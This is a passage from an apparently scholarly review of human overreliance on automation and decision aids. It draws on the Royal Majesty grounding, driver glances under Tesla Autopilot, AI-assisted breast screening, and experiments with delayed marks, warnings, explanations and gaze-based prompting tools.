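According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver came loose 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed and ignores wind and current. The autopilot could not detect the switch and kept steering by the receiver's positions. The ship drifted off its route for more than 33 hours, while a map on the radar screen showed it on course.

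The receiver displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" to show that it had lost the satellites. The officers knew what the letters meant, and they read coordinates from the same small screen every hour to plot the ship's position. All of them testified that they had not seen the letters before the grounding, though the crew noticed them immediately afterwards. NTSB investigators concluded that the officers had read the coordinates without noticing the letters. An eye tracker would probably have recorded regular looks at the receiver, which a researcher could have mistaken for verification.

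The officers also had several sources of information that did not depend on GPS.

| Source | What it could have told the officers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Loran-C, a separate radio navigation receiver | The ship's true position | The last officer on watch treated it as a backup and did not check it |
| Depth alarm | That the water was too shallow, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding | Someone had left it at zero, the harbour setting |
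| Radar | That Nantucket was nearby | The last officer used one radar, set to a range of 6 miles instead of 12 |
| Buoys | That the ship was not in the shipping lanes | One officer mistook another buoy for the first one, and the next officer never saw the second |
| Lookouts | That there were unfamiliar lights, and later discoloured water ahead | The last officer acknowledged their reports but did nothing |

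The captain visited the bridge often and checked both the chart and the map. But the positions on both came from the same receiver, so comparing them could not reveal the error. The crew also relied on an alarm that compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, the alarm was comparing two nearly identical calculations and could not sound. Looking at more displays helps operators verify information only if the displays don't share the same fault.

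NTSB investigators blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, along with poor training, equipment design and procedures. They suggested that the detailed map had biased the officers' decisions, and that three and a half years of reliable GPS had made a second source seem unnecessary. They also saw a primary/backup inversion, Wiener and Curry's 1980 term for when operators wait for a backup alarm instead of monitoring the main indicators. This is reliance in the sense used for the red-light experiments, except that the officers probably didn't know their alarm could miss this kind of fault.

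### Hindsight and the missing safe voyages

The investigators had no recording of where the officers looked, and testimony is less reliable. One officer said he compared the GPS and Loran-C receivers at 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. on the day of the grounding and found their positions about a mile apart. But if the ship had drifted steadily, the GPS position would already have been about 14 miles wrong by 5 p.m. The NTSB found no evidence of a fault in the Loran-C and concluded that the officers had not deliberately cross-checked the receivers.

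Hindsight also makes warning signs look clearer than they were. NTSB investigators wrote that the last officer would have detected Nantucket if he had increased the radar's range, but they already knew Nantucket was there. The officer had a map that showed the ship on course, and he explained a missing buoy by supposing that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". Each sign had a possible harmless explanation, and he did not know that the ship would run aground.

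The investigators made some allowance for what the last officer believed at the time. They considered it reasonable that he did not respond when a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship, partly because the position it called was about 17 miles from where he thought he was. They were less forgiving about the lights, which also didn't fit his supposed position. The difference may be justified, because the radio call was less urgent and less clearly meant for him. Not every criticism depends on hindsight. The captain's standing orders already required officers to report a buoy they had failed to see, but the last officer told the captain that he had seen it.

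A single accident also lacks a comparison group. When a ship runs aground because nobody noticed a GPS failure, investigators will always find the crew's checks inadequate, since a crew that caught the failure would probably have avoided the shoal. Researchers would need records of uneventful voyages with and without the map to learn whether it made officers check less. The NTSB cites a study that found inadequate knowledge of equipment contributed to 35 of 100 marine accidents. Nobody can tell how much such gaps increase the risk without knowing how common they are on ships that arrive safely.

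### Where drivers look when the car steers

Recordings of everyday driving do allow glances with and without assistance to be compared, because the same people drive both ways. In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando and colleagues (2021) analysed glances around 290 non-emergency occasions when drivers switched off Autopilot on the highway. Drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time with Autopilot on than with it off. They also made fewer driving-related glances off the road, and their most frequent and longest glances were down or towards the centre console for purposes unrelated to driving. Of these, 22% lasted more than two seconds, the time a car at 110 km/h takes to travel about 61 metres. Glances at the road hardly changed in length.

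In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, a study of 16 Tesla owners, glances down and towards the centre console increased immediately after drivers switched Autopilot on. The increase may grow as drivers form habits. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, describe an earlier four-week trial with a Volvo that could keep its lane and control its speed. Late in that trial, drivers were more likely to take their eyes or hands off driving when using this system than when driving manually.

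Drivers choose when to use these systems, though, and they may choose easy stretches of road where they would look away more anyway. *Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement* compared periods when 19 drivers had assistance on with periods when it was available but off. They looked away more and were more likely to browse their phones with it on, but they still chose when to use it. *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention* partly addresses this problem by following ten drivers on the same busy commuting route for a week. With Autopilot on, these drivers also made longer single glances, and their longest total time with eyes off the road increased.

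The size of the effect is less certain. *On the Forces of Driver Distraction* (2023) cites one study that found no difference in how long drivers looked away from the road with and without assistance. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) compares a model's predictions with recordings from 2022 and 2023. The model slightly overestimated the length of glances inside the car when lane centring was on and underestimated it when it was off, so the real difference was smaller than predicted. However, the model did not include the traffic and pedestrians that drivers encountered.

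These findings fit the prediction that operators look away from a task once automation takes it over. Like the results from the automated joystick task, they only partly apply to decision aids, which would leave the steering to the driver. The recordings also don't show how many hazards drivers missed because they looked away.

### Older software in breast screening

Screening programmes have comparison groups, which accident reports lack, and their records cover far more cases than any eye-tracking study. These records include cancers found at screening and interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening mammogram and before the next one is due.

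*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms that US radiologists read with older detection software and 129,807 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. In a set of 1.6 million mammograms described by NEJM Clinician, the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9% at centres that adopted the software, and sensitivity did not change.

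One reason may be that the software marked so much healthy tissue. Lehman and colleagues estimate that for every 1,000 women, even on optimistic assumptions, it would help radiologists find one extra cancer while producing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. On Meyer's account, so many false marks should weaken compliance, so a correct mark might not persuade a radiologist to recall a woman. Radiologists could still have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance.

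Among 107 radiologists who read both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. The software could have made them miss cancers, but Lehman and colleagues urge caution because this is a subgroup result. These radiologists also used the software at some sites and not at others, so differences between the sites could have contributed.

An English trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), had a more favourable result. One reader with the software found 198 of 227 cancers, and two readers without it found 199. The single reader recalled slightly more women (3.9% compared with 3.4%). This result doesn't contradict the US records, because the trial tested whether software could replace a second reader, whereas the US records compared readings with and without software.

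### Current AI in breast screening

Results with current AI are better. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women in Germany. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviews research that includes the randomised MASAI trial in Sweden and a study in South Korea. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives results from Denmark's national programme.

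| Country | Cancers found per 1,000 women, without AI → with AI | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 5.7 → 6.7 | 38.3 → 37.4 per 1,000 |
| Sweden | 5.0 → 6.4 | 20 → 22 per 1,000 |
| South Korea | 5.0 → 5.7 | No significant change |
| Denmark | 7.0 → 8.2 | About 20% fewer |

The Swedish recall figures come from an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. The programmes used AI in different ways, so the gains do not show that the AI's marks improved anyone's search. In MASAI, the AI marked images but also decided whether one or two radiologists would read them. In another Swedish trial, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the AI acted as an extra reader and radiologists could not see its results. Adding the AI still improved detection compared with double reading alone, so AI can do this without affecting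 where radiologists look in their initial search.

Interval cancers are a better test of what screening misses. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the MASAI trial had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that the rate with AI was not more than 20% higher. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, mostly because radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening. The interval cancer rate was only 0.21 per 1,000 lower. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm.

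Many interval cancers are also weak evidence of how well radiologists searched. According to *Benefits and harms of mammography screening*, experts who re-read earlier mammograms judged that radiologists had overlooked about 35% of interval cancers and that the rest had not been visible. If that share applied to MASAI, radiologists without AI would have overlooked about 0.6 cancers per 1,000 women. The trial's confidence interval allows for up to 18% more interval cancers with AI, or about 0.3 per 1,000. So even this large trial can't rule out that AI increased overlooked cancers by half, although its best estimate is that interval cancers fell.

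### How good results can hide a poorer search

Gains on marked cancers can outweigh losses on unmarked ones in a programme's total, as they did with the targets in Drew and colleagues' first experiment. Patient Care Online describes a test of the older software in which 19 radiologists read the same mammograms with and without it. Their overall sensitivity barely changed, at 62% with the software and 63.2% without. But with the software they caught more of the visible masses it marked and fewer of those it left unmarked.

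The German records allow a rough check for the same pattern with current AI. The software tagged more than half of all examinations as normal. It also showed an alert if a radiologist had dismissed an examination that it had classified as highly suspicious. The table below covers only examinations tagged as normal. In the comparison group, the software also calculated tags, but neither radiologist submitted a report using the AI viewer. The rates are calculated from counts that Eisemann and colleagues report.

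| Examinations that the AI tagged as normal | At least one radiologist used the AI viewer | Neither radiologist used it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

At the comparison group's rate, radiologists using the AI viewer would have found about 36 cancers among these women instead of 20. They may have missed some because the tag reassured them. But the numbers are small enough that the difference could plausibly be due to chance, and radiologists chose which examinations to read with the AI viewer, so the two groups of women may have differed. The higher recall rate is also some evidence that radiologists didn't simply accept the tag.

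Even if the tag did cause radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the programme would still have gained more detections than it lost. Radiologists changed their assessment after 1,077 alerts, and 204 of the women involved turned out to have cancer. A second reader might have caught some of those cancers without the alert, but the losses would outweigh the gains only if more than 188 of the 204 would have been caught anyway.

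Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. The tag may have made them hurry and search less carefully, or the tagged mammograms may have been easier to read. Eisemann and colleagues could not measure reading times in the comparison group. Those times would have helped to separate the two explanations. They plan to analyse interval cancers after two to three years of follow-up. Comparing their rates among women with normal tags in the two groups would better indicate whether radiologists using the AI missed more cancers.

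## Experiments that try to restore checking

A radiologist who sees a "normal" tag before examining a mammogram may search the image less carefully, so one remedy is to withhold the tag until the radiologist has reached a decision. Researchers have also tried changing the aid's mark, warning people about the aid's errors, explaining its advice, and tracking people's eyes so they can be prompted when they overlook something. Most of the experiments tested volunteers or students, and few recorded where people looked.

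### Letting people look first

Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared marks that appeared with the image and marks that appeared after a first look. Twenty untrained volunteers searched 1,000 mammograms under each condition, and 100 of the 1,000 contained a cancer. The simulated aid marked the cancer on 60 of those 100, marked the wrong place on 20, and marked nothing on 20. It also marked a quarter of the healthy images. With delayed marks, volunteers gave an answer, saw the image again with any marks, and answered again.

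Volunteers missed 21% of cancers when the marks were delayed and 29% when they appeared immediately, without raising more false alarms. The delay helped mainly when the mark was in the wrong place. When the mark was correct, delaying it raised the share of missed cancers from 6% to 11%. Kunar suggests that some volunteers stuck to their first answer even though the mark contradicted it.

The case for delaying the aid weakens as the aid improves. If Kunar's overall figures weight every cancer equally, delay no longer helps once the aid correctly marks more than about 85% of cancers. If they weight the three kinds of image equally, the threshold is about 74%.

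Volunteers did not search again on the second look, which lasted only 0.5 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for the first. They reported only whether there was a cancer, not where it was, so someone who missed the cancer but believed a misplaced mark still gave a correct answer. This way of scoring probably doesn't explain the benefit of delay, because wrong marks on healthy images caused about as many false alarms under both conditions. More likely, volunteers found some cancers before a mark could distract them and kept to that answer.

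Some similar evidence comes from radiologists. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) describes work by Zheng and colleagues in which marks shown after an initial reading had little effect. Marks that appeared with the image made radiologists miss more of the unmarked targets.

People may search less thoroughly on a first look, however, if they know that help is coming. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) tested this with non-expert observers in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* According to Kunar, the observers' eye movements covered less of the image on a first look before the marks appeared than in a search with no aid. Kunar considers the lower miss rate with delayed marks to be evidence against this worry, but the two results are compatible, because Kunar compared delayed marks with immediate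 ones and Du-Crow and colleagues compared them with no marks. A first look could be worse than an unaided search and still be better than a search with marks from the start.

Delaying the marks also requires a second decision on every image. When Kunar let volunteers choose whether to see the marks, they viewed them for only 34% of images and missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically.

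### Graded marks

A box reduces the aid's confidence to a yes or no. As an alternative, Kneusel and Mozer tinted satellite images red, more strongly where a neural network was more confident that there was a target. The target was a McDonald's restaurant seen from above, and two thirds of the images contained one. For comparison, they drew boxes around places where the network's confidence was above 50%. They ran two experiments with ninety people in each. In one, a buzzer sounded after a wrong click and people could guess again, while in the other they had a single guess.

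| | No highlighting | Boxes | Graded tint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants found, repeated guesses | 43.9% | 62.8% | 70.7% |
| Restaurants found, single guess | 18% | 29% | 34% |
| Time before giving up on an image with no restaurant (repeated guesses) | 9.4 s | 9.6 s | 11.3 s |

In the single-guess experiment, both kinds of highlighting also increased false alarms. The tint's advantage over boxes was borderline significant (p = 0.057) on a measure that combines hits and false alarms.

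With repeated guesses, the tint helped people find even the restaurants that the network had rated below 50%, which had no box. People may have been following more advice rather than searching more independently, since a restaurant rated at 30% still had a faint tint. If the network had given a restaurant almost no chance, the area would have stayed grey, and people might have neglected it just as they neglect places without a box. Kneusel and Mozer did not record gaze, so they could not tell whether people looked more at the grey areas.

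People also took longer with the tint than with boxes on images without a target, which make up nearly all images in screening. If only 1% of 1,000 images contained a target and the differences between tint and boxes stayed the same, people using the tint would find 0.8 more targets but spend 28 more minutes on the images without one. That is about 35 minutes for each extra target. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a missed target is.

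### Warnings and practice with failures

Warning people about an aid's errors is much easier than redesigning its marks. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) tested two warnings in three experiments, each with 40 untrained volunteers. Half read about the benefits of the marks and half about their dangers.

The mild warning said that using the marks incorrectly was likely to make people miss a cancer. It had no significant effect on misses or false alarms. The strong warning said that people can rely on the marks and fail to search properly, that the marks were often wrong, and "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". When half of the images contained a cancer, volunteers with this warning missed fewer cancers on images with a misplaced mark and raised fewer false alarms on healthy images with a mark. They did not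 miss significantly more of the correctly marked cancers.

Surprisingly, people told to ignore the marks still benefited from them. An organisation that wanted its staff to ignore an aid would switch it off. The warning seems to have worked because people only partly obeyed it, so it is hard to predict how a professional would respond to it every day for a year.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain because the experiment had no group with neutral instructions. One group read the strong warning, and the other read that the marks were accurate and that they should use them. The difference between the groups could come from the warning, the encouragement, or both. The warned group did not search for longer, responding after an average of 1.6 seconds compared with 1.7 seconds in the other group. They may have looked at different places or judged the same places more carefully, but Kunar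 and Watson did not track their eyes.

When only a tenth of the images contained a cancer, the strong warning reduced false alarms but not misses. In that experiment, 245 of the 305 marks were wrong, so volunteers had good reason to doubt a mark. But a warning that marks are often wrong gives people less reason to search where there is no mark. Cancers are even rarer in real screening, so this experiment is the better guide to it. The result suggests that a warning would mainly prevent unnecessary recalls.

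Seeing the aid fail may teach people more than reading that it can fail. In the life-support experiments, students who had seen the aid miss faults during training were better at catching such misses, but they did not check its diagnoses more carefully. Training therefore has to include each kind of error that matters, but designers may not know all of them in advance.

Practice can also give a false impression of how often the aid fails. A trainee who sees three failures in 20 cases could reasonably estimate an error rate of 15%. If the real rate is 1%, the trainee will check too much at first, and may then stop checking after a long run of correct advice. Telling trainees the real rate, as well as showing them examples, would reduce this problem.

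### Explanations and displayed confidence

Warren and colleagues divide remedies for overreliance on AI into those that encourage people to consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the AI and its reliability. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence belong to the second group. They can help people decide when to check its advice but also give them more to read.

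*Engaging with AI* (2025) measured how much people followed an AI's correct and incorrect suggestions before and after they received explanations. Neither written nor visual explanations significantly improved how well people distinguished good advice from bad.

Recent records of gaze and clicks suggest that explaining automated advice may not make people check the underlying information more. In a 2025 intensive-care experiment, doctors who had explanations did not look more at the patient's data when the advice was unsafe. In a 2026 fact-checking experiment, explanations seem to have replaced some reading of the source documents.

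An explanation can safely replace checking only if it contains the evidence that would expose an error, as a faithful quotation from a document may. A description of how the aid reached its answer may lack that evidence, because faulty input can lead to a coherent explanation of a wrong answer.

Displayed confidence is more clearly useful for helping operators choose which cases to check, as the earlier checking rule can illustrate. Suppose an aid is wrong in 5% of 1,000 cases, each uncaught error loses 100 points and each check loses 3. Checking every case loses 3,000 points, and checking none loses 5,000. If the aid can separate 800 cases with a 1% error rate from 200 cases with a 21% error rate, an operator who checks only the 200 loses 600 points on checks and 800 on the eight remaining errors, for a total of 1,400.

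So the operator does better by looking at the raw data in only a fifth of the cases. This depends on accurate confidence figures. If the aid assigns its highest confidence to its worst errors, the display directs the operator away from the cases that need checking. In the Nottingham mammography study, low scores on false marks may have helped readers dismiss them, but a low score on a real cancer could lead readers to dismiss that too.

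An aid can also show its confidence in words. *The message matters* found that changing the aid's recommendation affected how well people detected rare cancers. Unlike a box, a written message beside the image does not draw the eye to one spot, but it also gives less help in finding a faint target.

### Showing people where they have looked

People are poor at remembering where they have looked, so a record of their own gaze might help them find the areas they missed. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* (Drew and Williams, 2017) tested this idea in six experiments with 109 observers, who searched for a faint coloured shape, usually in a photograph of an outdoor scene.

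In three experiments, observers could press a key to shade either the areas they had looked at or those they had not. Neither display improved accuracy. In the fourth, a grey mask covered the whole image and faded wherever they looked, so they could not avoid the feedback. The mask made them much slower but no more accurate.

In the last two experiments, observers gave an answer, then saw highlights on the 10 of 24 areas where they had looked least, and could change their answer. Accuracy, measured as the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, rose from 0.66 to 0.79 in one experiment but did not improve in the other, which used more frequent targets. Drew and Williams think the improvement was probably due to chance. The highlighted areas included the target in only about 8% of the images that had one, and observers did no better on those images.

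That 8% also shows the limits of reminding observers about neglected areas. They had usually spent some time looking near the target, so the reminders could not correct most of their misses. Many people look at a target without recognising it, and a map of their gaze would wrongly suggest that they had checked that area. The feedback also treats all neglected areas alike, although most contain nothing. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, from the same year, reports another set of experiments in which such feedback did not help.

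### Prompting people about what they have missed

A more ambitious tool combines gaze data with information about events on the display. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested one with 25 students, most of whom had military training. Each student commanded three drones in a simulated mission to protect a convoy, using three large screens and a tabletop display. An eye tracker monitored gaze on the main map screen. If a student did not look at an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the tool showed a message, changed a colour or made part of the screen blink.

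Each student completed one mission with the tool and one without. The score combined the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the reporting of late air strikes. Students scored significantly higher with the tool overall, but only those who used it in their second mission did better with it. Those who used it first scored about the same in both missions.

This could mean that the tool helps only people who already know the task, as Jei and colleagues suggest. A simpler possibility is that the tool and practice helped by similar amounts. The two benefits would then add up for students who had the tool second and cancel out for those who had it first. The average over both orders would still be a fair estimate of the tool's effect. An experiment with separate groups, or with enough training to remove the practice effect, could distinguish between these explanations.

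The gaze results are weak evidence of how the tool worked. Median looking time at the convoy's health bar fell from 19.0 to 13.2 seconds, and individual fixations there became shorter. But these were the only two significant results among 16 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. The convoy may also have needed less watching because students protected it better. The gaze measures covered how long and how often students looked, but not how soon they looked at a change after a prompt.

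In interviews, 88% of the students said they had not noticed the prompts. Jei and colleagues take this to mean that the tool was unobtrusive. Students may have read the messages as an ordinary part of the display, since some described acting on them. The prompts did not significantly shorten the time to the first decision after an interruption, when students most needed to catch up.

Air traffic controllers have tried a similar system. Rataj, Ohneiser and colleagues, in *Attention*, describe software that ranks events by urgency and importance, then checks whether the controller is looking at the most important one. If the controller overlooks it, the software draws a frame around the aircraft's label. If the event remains unresolved, the software adds a flashing light and then a glowing one. Before designing it, the researchers surveyed 85 Romanian controllers about how they scan and prioritise,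 partly so that the prompts would not interrupt a scan that was about to reach the event anyway.

Hungarian controllers who tried the system in simulated traffic reported a lower workload and better awareness, and said it helped them notice things they would otherwise have seen too late. These reports show that they liked the system, but people are poor judges of where they have looked, and probably also of what they would have missed. Durant, Wilkins and colleagues note in *Attention Guidance Agents with Eye-tracking* that the first tests of one such air traffic system had only five users and no clear comparison of performance with a baseline.

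Rataj and colleagues report that controllers in an earlier project, MINIMA, looked at relevant items sooner and their minds wandered less. MINIMA highlighted aircraft that controllers had neglected, but it also switched off some automation when they became less alert, so the return of some manual work may have contributed to the improvement.

### A gaze guide is also a decision aid

A tool that shows operators where to look can, like any other alert, miss an important event or point to an unimportant one. Operators may therefore come to scan less while it is silent or to ignore its prompts. Durant and colleagues also warn that several prompts at once can overload an operator who has to choose between them.

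Suppose an operator notices 80% of important changes without help. A guide detects 90% of these changes and prompts the operator about any they overlook, and the operator always responds. If the operator keeps scanning as before, the two together catch 98%. If the operator relaxes and would notice only half of the changes alone, the two still catch 95%, but the share caught among changes the guide misses falls from 80% to 50%. The total is still higher than without the guide, but the operator checks less, which is the problem the guide was meant to solve.

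When the guide gives no cue, it can mean that nothing has happened, that the operator has already looked at the right place, or that the guide has missed something. An operator who takes the absence of a cue as confirmation of a good scan would have less reason to look again.

Another weakness of gaze-aware tools is that they treat a look as evidence of attention. The tool in the convoy experiment gave no prompt if the student was already looking at the relevant area, so it would not have prompted the nine Boeing 747-400 pilots who looked at the wrong autopilot mode and did nothing. The air traffic system partly avoids this by strengthening its prompts again if an event stays unresolved, but that works only if the software can detect that the controller should have acted.

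Neither the convoy experiment nor the air traffic trial tested what happens when the guide fails. Researchers could let people use a reliable guide for several sessions, then withhold its prompts for a few important changes. A control group would face the same changes without ever having used the guide. If the people used to the guide took longer to look at those changes than the control group, or missed more of them, the guide would have weakened the scanning it was supposed to support.
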